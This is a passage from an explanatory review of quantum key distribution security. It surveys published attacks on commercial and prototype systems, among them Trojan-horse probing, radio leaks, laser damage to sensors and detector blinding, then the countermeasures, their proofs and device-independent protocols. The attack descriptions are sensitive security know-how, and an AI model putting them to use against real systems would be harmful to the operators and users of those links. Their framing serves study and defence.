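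*Timing attacks on practical quantum cryptographic systems* (2012) describes this as the first known attack on a commercial QKD system, but notes that the necessary mismatch was rare and unpredictable. The researchers also had access to the equipment and, according to *Attacks on practical quantum key distribution systems (and how to prevent them)* (2015), shifted the pulses only when the mismatch favoured them. They had replaced the system's laser with one that produced shorter pulses, although they argued that Eve could compress the original pulses herself. The experiment shows that a standard calculation could overstate how much of the key was secret on this hardware, but it does not show an outsider reading a customer's key.

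Zhao and colleagues described a countermeasure in which Bob randomly chooses, for each signal, which detector stands for 0. Eve may then know which detector clicked without knowing the bit. They warned that she could defeat the countermeasure by using reflected light to learn Bob's choice.

### Laboratories that leak

The first QKD prototype leaked secret information through the noise it made. Bernstein quotes Gilles Brassard, one of the inventors of BB84, who joked that the prototype was secure against any eavesdropper "who happened to be deaf". Later researchers measured less obvious leaks.

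Every optical component reflects a little light. In a Trojan-horse attack, Eve sends a bright pulse through the fibre into Alice's or Bob's device and analyses the reflected light. If the pulse has passed through the component that sets the bit or basis, the reflection carries information about that setting.

Jain, Anisimova and colleagues (2014), in *Trojan-horse attacks threaten the security of practical quantum cryptography*, used a Trojan-horse attack on Bob, the receiver in Clavis2, which was one of the two commercial systems in the 2010 blinding experiments. With only about three reflected photons per pulse, they identified Bob's basis correctly more than 90% of the time. This matters when Clavis2 runs the SARG04 protocol, in which Bob's choice of basis is the secret bit. It would not matter in BB84, which Clavis2 can also run, because there Bob announces his bases anyway.

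The attack would still have failed on Clavis2. The bright pulses caused false clicks in Bob's detectors, which raised the error rate enough to reveal Eve. A simulation showed that the same attack could work on a similar system with less noisy detectors. Better detectors would have made Clavis2 less secure, because nothing in its design was meant to stop the attack.

A sender's electronics can leak information even if Eve shines no light into the device. In *Deep-Learning-Based Radio-Frequency Side-Channel Attack on Quantum Key Distribution*, Baliuka, Stöcker and colleagues (2023) recorded radio waves from a sender they had built from common electronic parts. They trained a neural network to work out which of four polarisations the device was preparing. Very close to the circuit board, the network was right about 99% of the time. At 8 cm, it still did better than the 25% expected from random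 guessing.

At 2.5 metres, the researchers could not recover any of the key, but they could always tell whether the device was sending a key. A redesigned circuit reduced the leak, and a few millimetres of metal shielding lowered the network's accuracy to chance. But QKD devices need some opening for their light, and in front of a hole about 2 cm wide in the shielding, accuracy rose to just over 27%.

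Average accuracy is a poor measure of a leak, because losses in the fibre can again help Eve even when her accuracy is only 27%. Baliuka and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows 3% of the symbols for certain and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of about 27.3%. If the fibre normally loses about 97% of the pulses, she can block the ones she does not know, pass on the others without loss and learn the whole sifted key. Their own network was not nearly this selective, and keeping only its most confident predictions improved its accuracy only slightly.

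Engineers can also miss a leak by looking at the wrong wavelength. To keep Eve's light out, they add isolators, which let light through in one direction and block it in the other. In 2014, *Risk analysis of Trojan-horse attacks on practical quantum key distribution systems* noted that researchers had not explored whether Trojan-horse attacks were feasible at different wavelengths. *Wide-spectrum security of quantum key distribution* (Tan, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) says that tests typically cover only the system's operating wavelength.

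Researchers measured common components from 400 to 2,300 nanometres, a range from violet light to the infrared. In part of the infrared, an isolator let through at least 100,000 times more light in the direction it was meant to block than it did at its working wavelength. They then calculated how far three typical sender designs could distribute a key if an eavesdropper attacked at the best wavelength. One design kept more than 93% of its normal range. The other two kept well below 60%, although the isolators in all three worked as specified at the wavelength they were designed for.

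### Hardware that changes after the test

*Creation of backdoors in quantum communications via laser damage* (Makarov, Bourgoin and colleagues, 2015) showed that Eve can change a device's components from outside, even after an engineer has measured every component, included all the imperfections in the proof and sealed the device.

Alice's device in Clavis2 contained a light sensor that raised an alarm if someone injected extra light. The researchers damaged six of these sensors by sending a strong laser beam through the fibre for less than a minute each time. In every case, the damage was enough to open the system to a Trojan-horse attack. In half of the trials, the system kept producing keys as normal. In the others, somebody had to restart the software.

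Their second target was a receiver for signals sent through open air. A steel plate with a tiny hole in it blocked light from unusual angles, which Eve could otherwise use to choose which detector clicked. A ten-second laser pulse from 26 metres away melted the hole to about six times its original width without damaging anything else in the receiver.

Both damaged parts were countermeasures against earlier attacks. The team demonstrated the damage and measured its effects, but used models for the final step, stealing a key. In other tests, some patterns of laser light broke the equipment, which would have stopped the key exchange without helping Eve. ID Quantique, which employed one of the researchers, Matthieu Legré, was developing countermeasures for Clavis2.

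Components that do the same job can respond differently to strong laser light. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral side channels of wavelength-division multiplexer in quantum key distribution*, tested three types of a part that combines light of different wavelengths and is often the first thing Eve's laser would hit. Two types behaved normally up to the highest power available. In both samples of the third type, some of the light came out at new wavelengths. The researchers calculated that a Trojan-horse attack using this effect could cut the secure distance to below 66.9% of its original value.

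### Clicks that come too early

*Energy-time attack on detectors in quantum key distribution* (Zaitsev, Bizin and colleagues, 2026) reports a new weakness that the researchers found while looking for a known one. They tested two samples of a detector made by the Russian company QRate, checking whether the chance of a click rose faster with brightness than it should, which can help Eve to control a detector. In their main tests it rose only moderately faster, and the known attack would have caused an error rate of at least 16.7%, too high to produce a key.

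They also noticed that brighter pulses caused earlier clicks. When a pulse's energy increased about 100,000-fold, the click came more than 2 nanoseconds earlier, and the shift showed no clear sign of levelling off. The detector's gates opened every 3.2 nanoseconds. Bob uses the time of a click to decide which of Alice's signals it belongs to, so Eve might be able to move a click from one signal to the next by changing the pulse's brightness.

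Zaitsev and colleagues found that neither the security proofs nor current certification standards account for this energy-time effect. A recent security analysis of QRate's QKD system did not cover it either.

In the first of two proposed attacks, Eve looks for pulses in which Alice has accidentally sent two photons and measures both in a basis halfway between Alice's two. When the two results agree, Eve knows the bit with about 97% certainty. She then sends Bob a bright pulse that triggers both of his detectors, and the one that receives more light clicks first. Bob keeps only the first click. Eve learns the whole key while causing an error rate below 3%.

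This attack does not work against decoy states, which most modern systems use. The researchers say they included it to show how Eve could use the effect, not as a broadly practical attack.

The second attack targets a QRate prototype that does use decoy states. After each click, the prototype ignores further clicks for a short time. Eve interferes with its timing calibration, then uses the brightness of her pulses to move unwanted clicks into the period when Bob ignores them. The attack also depends on Bob randomly swapping the roles of his detectors, which is the countermeasure against time-shift attacks. Without the swapping, Eve could only make Bob record one of the two bit values, so the attack would probably fail.

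Both attacks are theoretical, and the team left testing them on a QKD system to future work. The second attack also depends on how this prototype calibrates itself and discards clicks. QRate has added a countermeasure to the prototype, but the researchers say it may not stop other attacks based on the same effect. The measurements, which are stronger evidence than the attacks, show that the models omitted a detector property that matters for security. They don't yet show that anyone can use it to steal a key.

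### How often new attacks appear

Zaitsev and colleagues estimate that researchers have found about one new attack a year since 2000. They list 24 papers, from the work on photon-number splitting in 2000 to the radio experiment in 2023. Three appeared before 2010, fourteen from 2010 to 2016, and seven from 2017 to 2023.

This counts papers rather than separate flaws or broken products. Two of the papers are about detector blinding, for example, and several exploit differences between detectors. The number also depends on how many people are looking for attacks, so a buyer can't work out from it how many flaws remain. But the papers do show that the list of known attacks has never stayed complete for long. A designer who in 2010 had blocked every attack published so far would have had no specific defence against laser damage, and one who had done the same in 2023 would have missed the energy-time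 effect.

### Can any device keep its secrets?

Bernstein argues that at least one kind of leak is unavoidable, even if the other flaws are engineering mistakes that better equipment might eventually remove. The proofs require Alice's choices of bits and bases to stay secret, but her equipment handles them as electrical signals, and by the laws of electromagnetism these signals affect the fields around them. A metal enclosure weakens the fields and makes them harder to interpret, but does not eliminate them.

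He also appeals to the holographic principle, an idea from theoretical physics that a distant surface encodes everything that happens inside a region. If this is true, he argues, an attacker with enough resources could read any physical secret from outside. The theorems would still be true, but they would not apply to any device, because none could meet the secrecy assumption.

Bernstein gives the example of an attacker who records radio signals and other sensor data around a QKD device for years and works out the keys later with better computers. This attack could be completed after Alice and Bob exchange the key, whereas supporters of QKD often say that an attack has to happen during the exchange. Bernstein admits that he has no experimental evidence that it would work, but he says nobody has shown that it must fail.

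The electromagnetic part of the argument is much stronger than the holographic part. It rests on well-tested physics, and the radio experiment confirmed that ordinary electronics can reveal almost every symbol at close range. The holographic principle is less certain, as Bernstein accepts, and even if it is true, a real eavesdropper might not be able to collect and decode the information. The radio evidence also has limits, since the researchers recovered no key at 2.5 metres and did no better than guessing through unbroken shielding. Some information may still have escaped in those cases, because their test could not detect accuracies less than about one percentage point above chance.

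One reply is that secrecy does not have to be perfect. If engineers can put an upper limit on a leak, theorists can include that limit in the proof, and Alice and Bob can shorten their key to compensate. *Practical security bounds against the Trojan-horse attack in quantum key distribution* (Lucamarini, Choi and colleagues, 2015) took this approach to reflected light three years before Bernstein's paper. It related how much information Eve could gain to the specifications of the optical components.

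The calculation starts with the most light that Eve could send through the fibre without destroying it. Tan and colleagues use a limit of 1.9 × 10²⁰ photons per second. Suppose the components weaken the light by a factor of 10¹⁷ on its way in and out, and that none is lost where it turns back. About 1,900 photons per second would then return to Eve. If Alice sends 1.25 billion pulses per second, that is about one reflected photon per 660,000 pulses. The proof converts this average into a limit on how well Eve can distinguish Alice's settings, and subtracts the corresponding amount from the key.

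Bounds of this kind have become more useful. In *Improved Finite-Key Security Analysis of Quantum Key Distribution Against Trojan-Horse Attacks* (2022), Navarrete and Curty write that most proofs ignored leakage from the devices, and that the few that included it predicted poor performance unless the isolation was very strong. Their bounds, which cover keys of finite length, allow much better performance. In *Improved security bounds against the Trojan-horse attack in decoy-state quantum key distribution* (2023), Li, Zheng and colleagues computed the bound numerically and obtained longer keys and distances than earlier formulas gave. *Experimental study of secure quantum key distribution with source and detection imperfections* (2022) applied such a bound to a real system, using measured reflections, but reflected light was the only leak of this kind it covered.

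This answers part of Bernstein's argument. A proof that allows for a small leak can still be worth something, so showing that perfect secrecy is impossible doesn't defeat it. But Bernstein makes the stronger claim that a sufficiently resourceful attacker could learn all the secrets. To refute that, engineers would need a reliable limit on how much information could escape by each route, and the existing bounds cover only some routes. The radio experiment, for instance, measured how well one attack worked, but a better receiver might learn more.

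The bounds also depend on assumptions of their own. *Numerical finite-key analysis of quantum key distribution* (2019) states that the protocol is insecure against a Trojan-horse attack unless the light Eve can inject is limited. The limit comes from the power at which optical components suffer damage. Tan and colleagues say that the true maximum is not known precisely and call their figure a plausible order-of-magnitude estimate. The calculation also assumes that the isolators and filters keep working under attack, which the laser-damage experiments give reason to doubt. Tan and colleagues found no general proof that covers another attack, in which Eve's light changes the component that encodes Alice's bits.

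Bernstein proposes studying how much an attack would cost instead of claiming that the laws of physics guarantee security. Designers could then use shielding, added noise and mathematical encodings to make attacks too expensive. Bounded leakage is more ambitious, because it limits the information that reaches Eve, whatever her budget or computing power. If engineers can justify the limit, it supports a real guarantee, but that guarantee depends on measurements of particular components as well as on quantum theory.

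## Did repairs that came with their own proofs hold?

Engineers have tried to repair blinded receivers in the same way as leaky senders, by including the flaw in the security proof. The best-documented attempt was on Clavis2, the ID Quantique system that researchers blinded in 2010. The countermeasure had its own proof, but Clavis2's detectors did not behave as that proof assumed.

### A proof for random efficiency

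In 2009, researchers warned ID Quantique in a confidential report that Clavis2 was vulnerable to blinding. In October 2010, the company applied for a patent on a countermeasure in which Bob randomly changes his detectors' efficiency, the probability that they register a photon. If his clicks come from single photons, halving the efficiency halves the number of clicks. Eve doesn't know which setting Bob is using for a given signal, so she should find it hard to imitate this pattern.

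Lim, Walenta and colleagues (2014), in *Random Variation of Detector Efficiency*, turned the idea into a protocol with a security proof. Bob switches between a higher efficiency η₁ and a lower one η₂, and records the share of signals he detects at each, R₁ and R₂. The proof assumes that clicks forced by Eve add the same amount, γ, to both rates, while ordinary photons add an amount proportional to the efficiency:

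R₁ = γ + aη₁ and R₂ = γ + aη₂.

Eliminating a gives the quantity that reveals the attack:

γ = (η₁R₂ − η₂R₁) / (η₁ − η₂).

The table shows what Bob would calculate with efficiencies of 0.2 and 0.1.

| Situation | R₁ | R₂ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Eve forces every click, equally often at both settings | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Eve forces a tenth of the clicks at the higher setting | 0.02 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
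| Eve forces every click, in proportion to the efficiency | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |

Alice and Bob also use γ to decide how much to shorten their key. With an observed error rate e, the secret share of the sifted bits is

1 − h(γ/(2R₁) + e) − h(e),

where h is the binary entropy. If e is 1% and there is no attack, they keep 84% of the bits. When Eve forces a tenth of the clicks, they keep 59%. When she forces every click equally often at both settings, they keep nothing.

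In the last row, however, γ is zero, so Alice and Bob would keep 84% of a key that Eve knows completely. The proof excludes this case by assuming that a blinded detector responds to Eve's pulses the same way at both settings. Lim and colleagues stated the assumption openly. They thought it reasonable because Eve would want as much control as possible, and they knew of no attack that forced clicks in proportion to the efficiency. They also said that their countermeasure did not cover every attack on detectors, and gave the time-shift attack as an example.

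### The test on Clavis2

Later in 2014, ID Quantique implemented a simpler version as a firmware patch. The hardware could not switch between two non-zero efficiencies from one signal to the next, so the patch suppressed a random 2% of the detector gates, reducing the efficiency to zero for those gates. With η₂ = 0, the formula becomes γ = R₂, and any click during a suppressed gate is suspicious. Electrical interference can very rarely cause such a click, so the system stopped working only after 15 of them in its lifetime, and then had to be serviced by the factory.

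Lim and colleagues had already argued that this simple version might not stop blinding, because Eve might find pulses that never cause a click without a gate. Huang, Sajeed and colleagues checked this in *Testing random-detector-efficiency countermeasure in a commercial system reveals a breakable unrealistic assumption* (2016). Two of the six authors worked at ID Quantique and supplied the patch. The other four, at the University of Waterloo, tested it independently, and all six agreed on the results.

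The patch did stop the original attack, in which Eve's pulse arrives just after a gate. A pulse strong enough to cause a click every time after a normal gate would also cause some clicks when Bob suppressed the gate. To avoid this, Eve would have had to control the pulse's energy to within about 1.5%, and the testers expected ordinary changes in temperature and equipment to expose her.

The testers then timed the pulse to arrive during the gate. Even in a blinded detector, the extra voltage during a gate amplifies the current that a bright pulse produces. They found a range of energies at which a pulse caused a click whenever the gate was present and Bob's basis matched Eve's, and never otherwise. Suppressed gates produced no clicks, just as they would without an attack. This range gave Eve a margin of about 15% in each direction.

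The Waterloo team also tested the full countermeasure, which ID Quantique had not built. They lowered a detector's supply voltage by hand, reducing its efficiency from 22.6% to 12.8%. When they blinded the detector, a stronger pulse caused a click at both efficiencies, and a slightly weaker one caused a click only at the higher efficiency. Eve can therefore mix the two pulses to imitate the pattern Bob expects without an attack. In the example above, equal numbers of strong and weak pulses would give rates of 0.02 and 0.01, and γ would be zero. Huang and colleagues expected that adding more efficiency levels would not stop the attack, because Eve could add more pulse strengths.

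These measurements showed that Eve can force clicks in proportion to the detector's efficiency, which the new proof had assumed she could not do. Unlike the original proofs, the new one allowed for blinding, but it described blinded detectors incorrectly.

The team measured the detectors and worked out what Eve could do, but did not steal a key from an installed system. They could also take measurements inside the equipment, while an outsider would have to find the right pulse energy for a particular unit, probably after several failed sessions. Huang and colleagues point out that Clavis2 treats such failures as normal and recovers automatically, but it remains uncertain how easily a real attacker could succeed. The guarantee fails however difficult the attack is, because the proofs are supposed to hold even if Eve knows everything about the equipment.

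### Dimming the light at random

In *Robust countermeasure against detector control attack in practical quantum key distribution system*, Qian, He and colleagues (2019) proposed a related repair that requires no knowledge of the detector's electronics. Bob places an attenuator in front of each detector and randomly lets through all or half of the light.

If Eve chooses the wrong basis, half of her pulse reaches each detector. If she chooses the right basis but Bob's attenuator is on, half of it again reaches the detector. So a pulse strong enough to cause a click through the attenuator also causes clicks and errors when her basis is wrong and the attenuator is off. If she makes her pulses weak enough to avoid this, most of them fail to cause a click when the attenuator is on, and Bob's detection rate falls by much more than half.

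Qian and colleagues proved that Eve cannot keep both the error rates and the detection rates within normal limits. They tested this with an attack that controls detectors without blinding them. When Eve kept the error rates just below the 11% limit, Bob detected 7.6 times as many signals without attenuation as with it, while the normal ratio is about 2. When she kept the ratio close to 2, the error rates exceeded 21%.

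The proof does not cover blinding, because the attenuator also dims the light that keeps the detector blind, so the two half-strength pulses may no longer have the same effect. Qian and colleagues acknowledged this and argued that blinding would be detectable in other ways, such as by a high current and an electrical disturbance each time the attenuator switched. But Acheva, Zaitsev and colleagues (2023), in *Automated verification of countermeasure against detector-control attack in quantum key distribution*, wrote that random attenuation needed further tests. Melkonian, Bulavkin and colleagues (2026), in *Countermeasure against detector-blinding attack with estimation of secret-key leakage*, list variable attenuators among the countermeasures that failed against pulsed blinding, in which Eve blinds the detectors only intermittently.

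### A protocol that still trusted its detectors

Designers can look for a protocol whose proof does not depend on the detectors, instead of describing the detectors more accurately. Lo, Curty and Qi (2011) proposed one in *Measurement-device-independent quantum key distribution*. Alice and Bob both send signals to a measuring station that Eve may control, so the detectors do not need to be trusted. However, the protocol requires photons from two separate lasers to interfere, which is difficult in practice.

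In *Detector-device-independent quantum key distribution* (2014), Lim, Korzh and colleagues tried to get the same protection with simpler equipment. In their scheme, Alice sends Bob a photon, and he encodes a random choice in the path it takes through his receiver. Four detectors perform a joint measurement that shows only how his choice relates to Alice's. Someone who knows which detector clicked, but not what Bob chose, cannot work out the bit. They described the scheme as secure against all detector side-channel attacks and claimed the "same level of security" as the version with a separate station.

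Qi (2014), in *Trustworthiness of detectors in quantum key distribution with untrusted detectors*, soon questioned this. If Eve had built Bob's measuring device, it could use extra light that she sent in to detect his choices. It could then pass them on to her through which detections it reported, since Bob publicly announces which signals he has detected. The proposal ruled out this attack by assuming that the device leaks nothing. Qi also warned that blinding might work even on equipment Bob had built himself, if his detectors differed in ways he had not measured.

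*Insecurity of detector-device-independent quantum key distribution* (Sajeed, Huang and colleagues, 2016) showed how Eve can attack the simplified scheme. When Alice and Bob send signals to a separate station, Bob encodes his choice in light from his own laser. In the simplified scheme, he encodes it in light that arrives from outside, so Eve can replace Alice's photon with a bright pulse. The amount of light that reaches each detector then depends on whether Bob's basis matches hers. If only one of the four detectors is active, she can blind it and make it click only when the bases match, as in attacks on BB84.

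With all four detectors active, a pulse in the matching basis sends equal amounts of light to two of them, so both should click. The original proposal relied on this: bright light would very probably cause double clicks, which would raise the error rate. But this works only if the detectors respond to bright light in similar ways, an unstated assumption about devices the scheme was supposed not to trust.

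Sajeed and colleagues used measurements of two blinded detectors from Clavis2 to show that the assumption can fail. The detectors needed different pulse energies and responded at slightly different times, so Eve could trigger one without the other. She could learn the whole key without causing errors or double clicks.

In the same month, several of the original proposers published their own analysis, *Detector-device-independent QKD* (Boaron, Korzh and colleagues, 2016). They accepted that the scheme was not equivalent to the one with a separate station. They had a formal proof only for when Eve sends light at the level of single photons, but they still expected Bob's statistics to reveal blinding. They argued that if one detector is more sensitive than another, Eve can trigger the more sensitive one alone but never the other one alone, so she cannot reproduce the normal pattern of clicks.

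The Clavis2 measurements contradict this argument. Eve could change which detector was easier to trigger by changing the brightness of the blinding light. Sajeed and colleagues did not attack a complete system of this type, but they did not need to, because the claim was that the detectors' behaviour did not matter. A later review, *The future of secure communications* (2025), describes the scheme as vulnerable to attacks on its detectors and on other parts of Bob's receiver.

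### Estimating how much has leaked

Most countermeasures only raise an alarm, and Alice and Bob then discard the whole key. Some newer ones estimate how many bits Eve could have learned, so Alice and Bob can remove her information through privacy amplification.

Gras, Rusca and colleagues (2020), in *Countermeasure against quantum hacking using detection statistics*, divided each detector into two parts, called pixels. Alice's faint pulses trigger both pixels together only by chance, but a bright pulse tends to trigger both. Let r be the observed rate of double clicks divided by the rate expected by chance, so that r = 1 without an attack. For identical pixels and a very long key, the share of the raw key that Eve can know is at most

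√p / (1 − √p) × (√r − 1),

where p is the probability that Eve detects light from Alice's pulse and also picks Bob's basis. If Alice's pulses contain 0.5 photons on average, none is lost before reaching Eve, and both bases are equally likely, p is about 0.2. An r of 1.1 then limits Eve to about 4% of the key, and an r of 2 limits her to about 33%.

This bound again depends on how blinded detectors respond. Gras and colleagues, who worked at ID Quantique and the University of Geneva, acknowledged that the method fails if Eve can control the two pixels without restriction. Because they thought it impractical to test a detector under every possible attack, they assumed that one pixel is always more likely than the other to respond to Eve's pulses. They set up a superconducting detector so that this was true throughout the range they tested. Their assumption has better evidence than the 2014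 one, which nobody had tested on a blinded detector, but that evidence covers only one detector and one kind of attack.

Melkonian and colleagues retested random efficiency and confirmed that it does not work against continuous blinding, but found that pulsed blinding affects detectors differently. When they lowered the gate voltage, a pulse needed more than 20 times as much energy to force a click. Half that energy was still enough to trigger a detector at the normal voltage, so if Eve sends such a pulse while Bob is using the normal voltage and a different basis from hers, both of his detectors click.

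Bob knows how often he used each voltage, so he can use these double clicks to estimate how many bits Eve has forced. Suppose she sends a million false signals, a tenth of them strong, and Bob uses the normal voltage 1% of the time. Her basis differs from Bob's half the time, so she causes about 1,000,000 × ½ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 500 double clicks. When their bases match, she forces about 54,500 ordinary clicks.

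Double clicks also occur without an attack, so some of Eve's attack could go unnoticed. In a simulation of a 100-kilometre link, she could compromise at most about a third of the key this way. Alice and Bob would assume that she had compromised that much and shorten their key accordingly.

Melkonian and colleagues measured the detector at fixed voltages, whereas a working system would have to switch between them at random. Their method also needs a current monitor to rule out continuous blinding, with an alarm level low enough to keep the estimate valid.

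Monitors that measure a detector's current have the opposite weakness. Acheva and colleagues tested a simple one in a detector made by QRate for educational use. Under continuous blinding, the reading corresponded to almost 50 times the highest normal current, so the monitor easily exposed the attack. But it responded slowly and underestimated short bursts of current, so it missed many forms of pulsed blinding that would still have let Eve learn the key. The two methods might therefore work well together, but the combination still needs testing. In 2023, Acheva and colleagues wrote that nobody had independently tested and certified any countermeasure to blinding as secure, apart from protocols that don't require trusted detectors.

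### Why some repairs are stronger than others

The Clavis2 patch blocked a known attack but failed when the testers moved the pulse by a few nanoseconds. *Experimental demonstration of a coherent detector blinding attack* (2026) reports a similar weakness in continuous-variable QKD, which measures the wave properties of light instead of counting photons. A common circuit in these receivers prevents blinding with constant light because it responds only to changes in the light, but the researchers blinded the receiver by varying the light over time.

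A bound is stronger because it covers a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has tried, but it is only as reliable as its description of that class. The bounds on blinding depend on how a detector responds to light that Eve chooses, and she can vary its brightness, timing and wavelength. Decoy states, the repair for multi-photon pulses, rely mainly on the properties of light that Alice produces. Engineers can measure her source and shield it from incoming light, but Acheva and colleagues note that Bob has to let in everything that arrives through the fibre. This helps explain why decoy states became standard while repairs to detectors kept failing.

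Removing the assumption about detectors gives the strongest protection, because a proof that holds for any detector behaviour still holds if Eve discovers a new way to control them. Lo and colleagues could therefore claim that their protocol covers detector attacks "yet to be discovered", which no patch or bound described here can do. But much the same claim was made for the simplified scheme, which still depended on its detectors, so reviewers have to check that a protocol has really removed an assumption. Sending signals to a separate station is also less convenient and more expensive than ordinary QKD, so companies have a reason to keep repairing receivers.

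## Can a proof avoid trusting the device?

Measurement-device-independent QKD, the protocol with a separate station, needs no assumptions about the detectors because its proof allows Eve to control them. Device-independent QKD also drops the assumptions about the sources. Its proof relies on measured correlations instead of a model of how the devices work inside.

### Letting Eve run the detectors

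In the protocol of Lo and colleagues, Alice and Bob each send BB84 signals with decoy states to the station, usually called Charlie. Charlie lets the two pulses interfere and performs a Bell-state measurement, which shows how two photons are related without showing the state of either one. He announces which rounds succeeded and the result of each. Alice and Bob then announce their bases and keep the successful rounds in which the bases match.

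If Alice and Bob both used the straight basis, a successful measurement means that their bits differ, so Bob flips his to match Alice's. Charlie knows that the bits differed, but not whether Alice's was 0 or 1.

A dishonest Charlie could measure each photon separately in the straight basis, learn both bits and announce a success whenever they differ. This causes no errors in the straight basis, but it destroys information about the diagonal basis, so half of the diagonal rounds that Charlie announces as successful contain errors. Alice and Bob detect the errors when they compare a sample.

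The proof also covers every other way of cheating. Alice and Bob could each have created an entangled pair of photons, sent one to Charlie, and waited for the announcement before measuring the other. Nobody outside their laboratories could tell the difference. After the announcement, they would each hold one photon, and their error rates in the two bases would show how strongly these two photons were entangled, whatever Charlie had done. Blinding the station's detectors only lets Eve choose the announcements, which the proof already allows. *Measurement-device-independent quantum cryptography* (2014) adds that the station does not need protection against leaks either.

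Poor detectors reduce the number of successes but do not weaken the proof. In a simulation by Lo and colleagues, Alice and Bob could still produce a key over 200 km of fibre with a station that detected only 14.5% of the photons reaching it. A later variant, twin-field QKD, needs only one photon to reach the station, from either side, so its key rate falls with the square root of the fibre's transmission. Over 500 km, ordinary fibre passes about one photon in ten billion, the square root of which is one in 100,000. *Twin-Field Quantum Key Distribution* (Arslan, Shahmir and colleagues, 2025) reports that experiments have exceeded this distance, while most other protocols reach a few hundred kilometres.

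The sources still have to behave as the proof assumes. Lo and colleagues considered this a minor drawback, because Alice and Bob can test their own lasers in a protected laboratory and a more refined proof can allow for known imperfections. Unlike Bob in BB84, neither has to let in light from outside, so both can use isolators to block it. But there are now two senders to protect against reflected-light probing, radio leaks and laser damage.

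### The CHSH test

To drop the assumptions about sources as well, Alice and Bob treat their devices as closed boxes. Each box takes an input, which selects a measurement, and returns 0 or 1. They check the boxes with the CHSH test, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt.

In each test round, Alice and Bob each give their own box an independent random input, 0 or 1. The boxes win if their outputs are equal, unless both inputs are 1, in which case the outputs must differ.

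Suppose the boxes' answers are fixed in advance. The boxes can win whenever at least one input is 0 only if Alice's answer to 0 equals both of Bob's answers and her answer to 1 equals Bob's answer to 0. All four answers are then the same, so the boxes lose when both inputs are 1. They can therefore win for at most three of the four input pairs, or 75% of the time, even if they switch at random between lists of fixed answers.

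Physicists usually express the result as a score, S. For each pair of inputs, the correlation E is the share of rounds with equal outputs minus the share with different outputs, and

S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1).

Winning 75% of the time corresponds to S = 2, the classical limit. Measurements on entangled particles can make the first three correlations equal to 1/√2 (about 0.71) and the last one equal to −1/√2. S is then 2√2 (about 2.83), the highest value that quantum theory allows.

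If Eve had a list of every answer the boxes would give, those answers would be fixed in advance and S could not exceed 2. A higher score therefore means that the outputs contain some randomness she cannot predict. At 2√2, the boxes must share a maximally entangled state, which cannot be correlated with anything Eve holds. For scores in between, a formula used by Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms*, gives Eve's minimum uncertainty about each of Alice's bits. Written in terms of S, it is

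1 − h(½ + ½√(S²/4 − 1)),

where h is the binary entropy.

| Score S | Rounds won | Eve's minimum uncertainty per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 75.0% | 0 |
| 2.40 | 80.0% | 0.35 |
| 2.60 | 82.5% | 0.58 |
| 2.83 | 85.4% | 1 |

Error correction uses another h(Q) bits per key bit, where Q is the error rate. In one recent experiment, S was 2.576 and Q was 3.6%. At those values, Eve's uncertainty is at least 0.55 bits per key bit and error correction uses 0.22, leaving 0.33 secret bits. The BB84 formula would leave 0.55 at the same error rate. The standard device-independent protocol also tolerates less noise. *Experimental device-independent quantum key distribution between distant users* (Zhang, van Leent and colleagues, 2021) puts its limit at an error rate of 7.1%, compared with 11% for BB84, and uses a variant that raises the limit to 8.2%.

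These rates assume unlimited data. In a real run, a box's behavior in one round might also depend on what happened in earlier rounds. The entropy accumulation theorem shows that even then, Eve's total uncertainty over n rounds is at least n times the worst-case value for one round, minus a correction that grows only as √n.

### What the proof still assumes

Device-independent QKD removes the need to describe the quantum devices, but most of the other conditions remain.

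| Assumption | BB84 | Untrusted middle station | Device-independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum theory is correct | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sources emit the prescribed states | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detectors make the prescribed measurements | Yes | No | No |
| Alice's and Bob's laboratories do not leak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random choices are private | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary computers work as intended | Yes | Yes | Yes |
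| Nobody can alter the public messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Experimental quantum key distribution certified by Bell's theorem* (Nadlinger, Drmota and colleagues, 2021) considers isolation the most critical of these assumptions in practice. The CHSH test cannot check isolation, because the score would be exactly the same if Alice's box sent Eve a copy of every output by radio.

In experiments that test quantum theory, physicists often place the two boxes so far apart that no signal could travel between them in time to affect the result. That distance is not enough for cryptography, because a message that reaches Eve later still reveals the key, so Alice and Bob have to control what leaves their laboratories. Nadlinger and colleagues stored each half of an entangled pair in a single trapped ion. Before choosing a measurement, they moved the ion 3 micrometres out of the focus of its lens, which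 weakened its connection to the outside fibre by a factor of more than 10,000.

### Faking a high score

Several of the researchers who built the complete eavesdropper in Singapore also used bright light to fake the CHSH test. In *Experimentally faking the violation of Bell's inequalities*, Gerhardt, Liu and colleagues (2011) replaced the source of entangled photons with two devices that sent bright pulses to Alice's and Bob's detectors. The pulses followed a list of results that Eve had written in advance, so the true correlations were classical.

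In one version, a half-silvered mirror determined the measurement, as in the Singapore receiver, so Eve could again choose it herself. She could produce any score up to 4, the mathematical maximum. Every click on Alice's side coincided with one on Bob's, so the attack did not depend on missing photons. It worked because Eve controlled choices that must be independent of her for the test to be valid.

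The researchers then used a separate random source to choose each measurement. Eve's pulse now caused a click only if that choice matched the one she had prepared for, which happened half the time on each side. As usual in such experiments, the analysis kept only the rounds in which both sides registered a click. Those rounds followed Eve's list, and the score was 2.797. The researchers knew of no experiment with real entangled photons that had reached a detection efficiency of 50%, so a low detection rate would not have looked suspicious.

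This weakness is called the detection loophole. To close it, Alice and Bob must count every round, including those in which a detector doesn't click. Suppose each of them detects a share η of the particles and records a 0 for each missing click. With perfect, maximally entangled pairs, the score is 2√2η² + 2(1 − η)², which exceeds 2 only if η is above about 83%. Ordinary fibre loses about 17% of the light in about 4 km, before any losses in the detectors.

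Most long-distance experiments avoid this limit by storing the entanglement in atoms or ions. Alice's and Bob's atoms each emit a photon towards a middle station, where a suitable detection signals that the atoms are entangled. Alice and Bob choose their measurements only after this signal, so Eve cannot use it to select rounds that suit her list. Reading out an atom gives a result every time. Nadlinger and colleagues detected only about 2% of the emitted photons, but the losses just made them wait longer for each entangled pair.

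### Devices that remember

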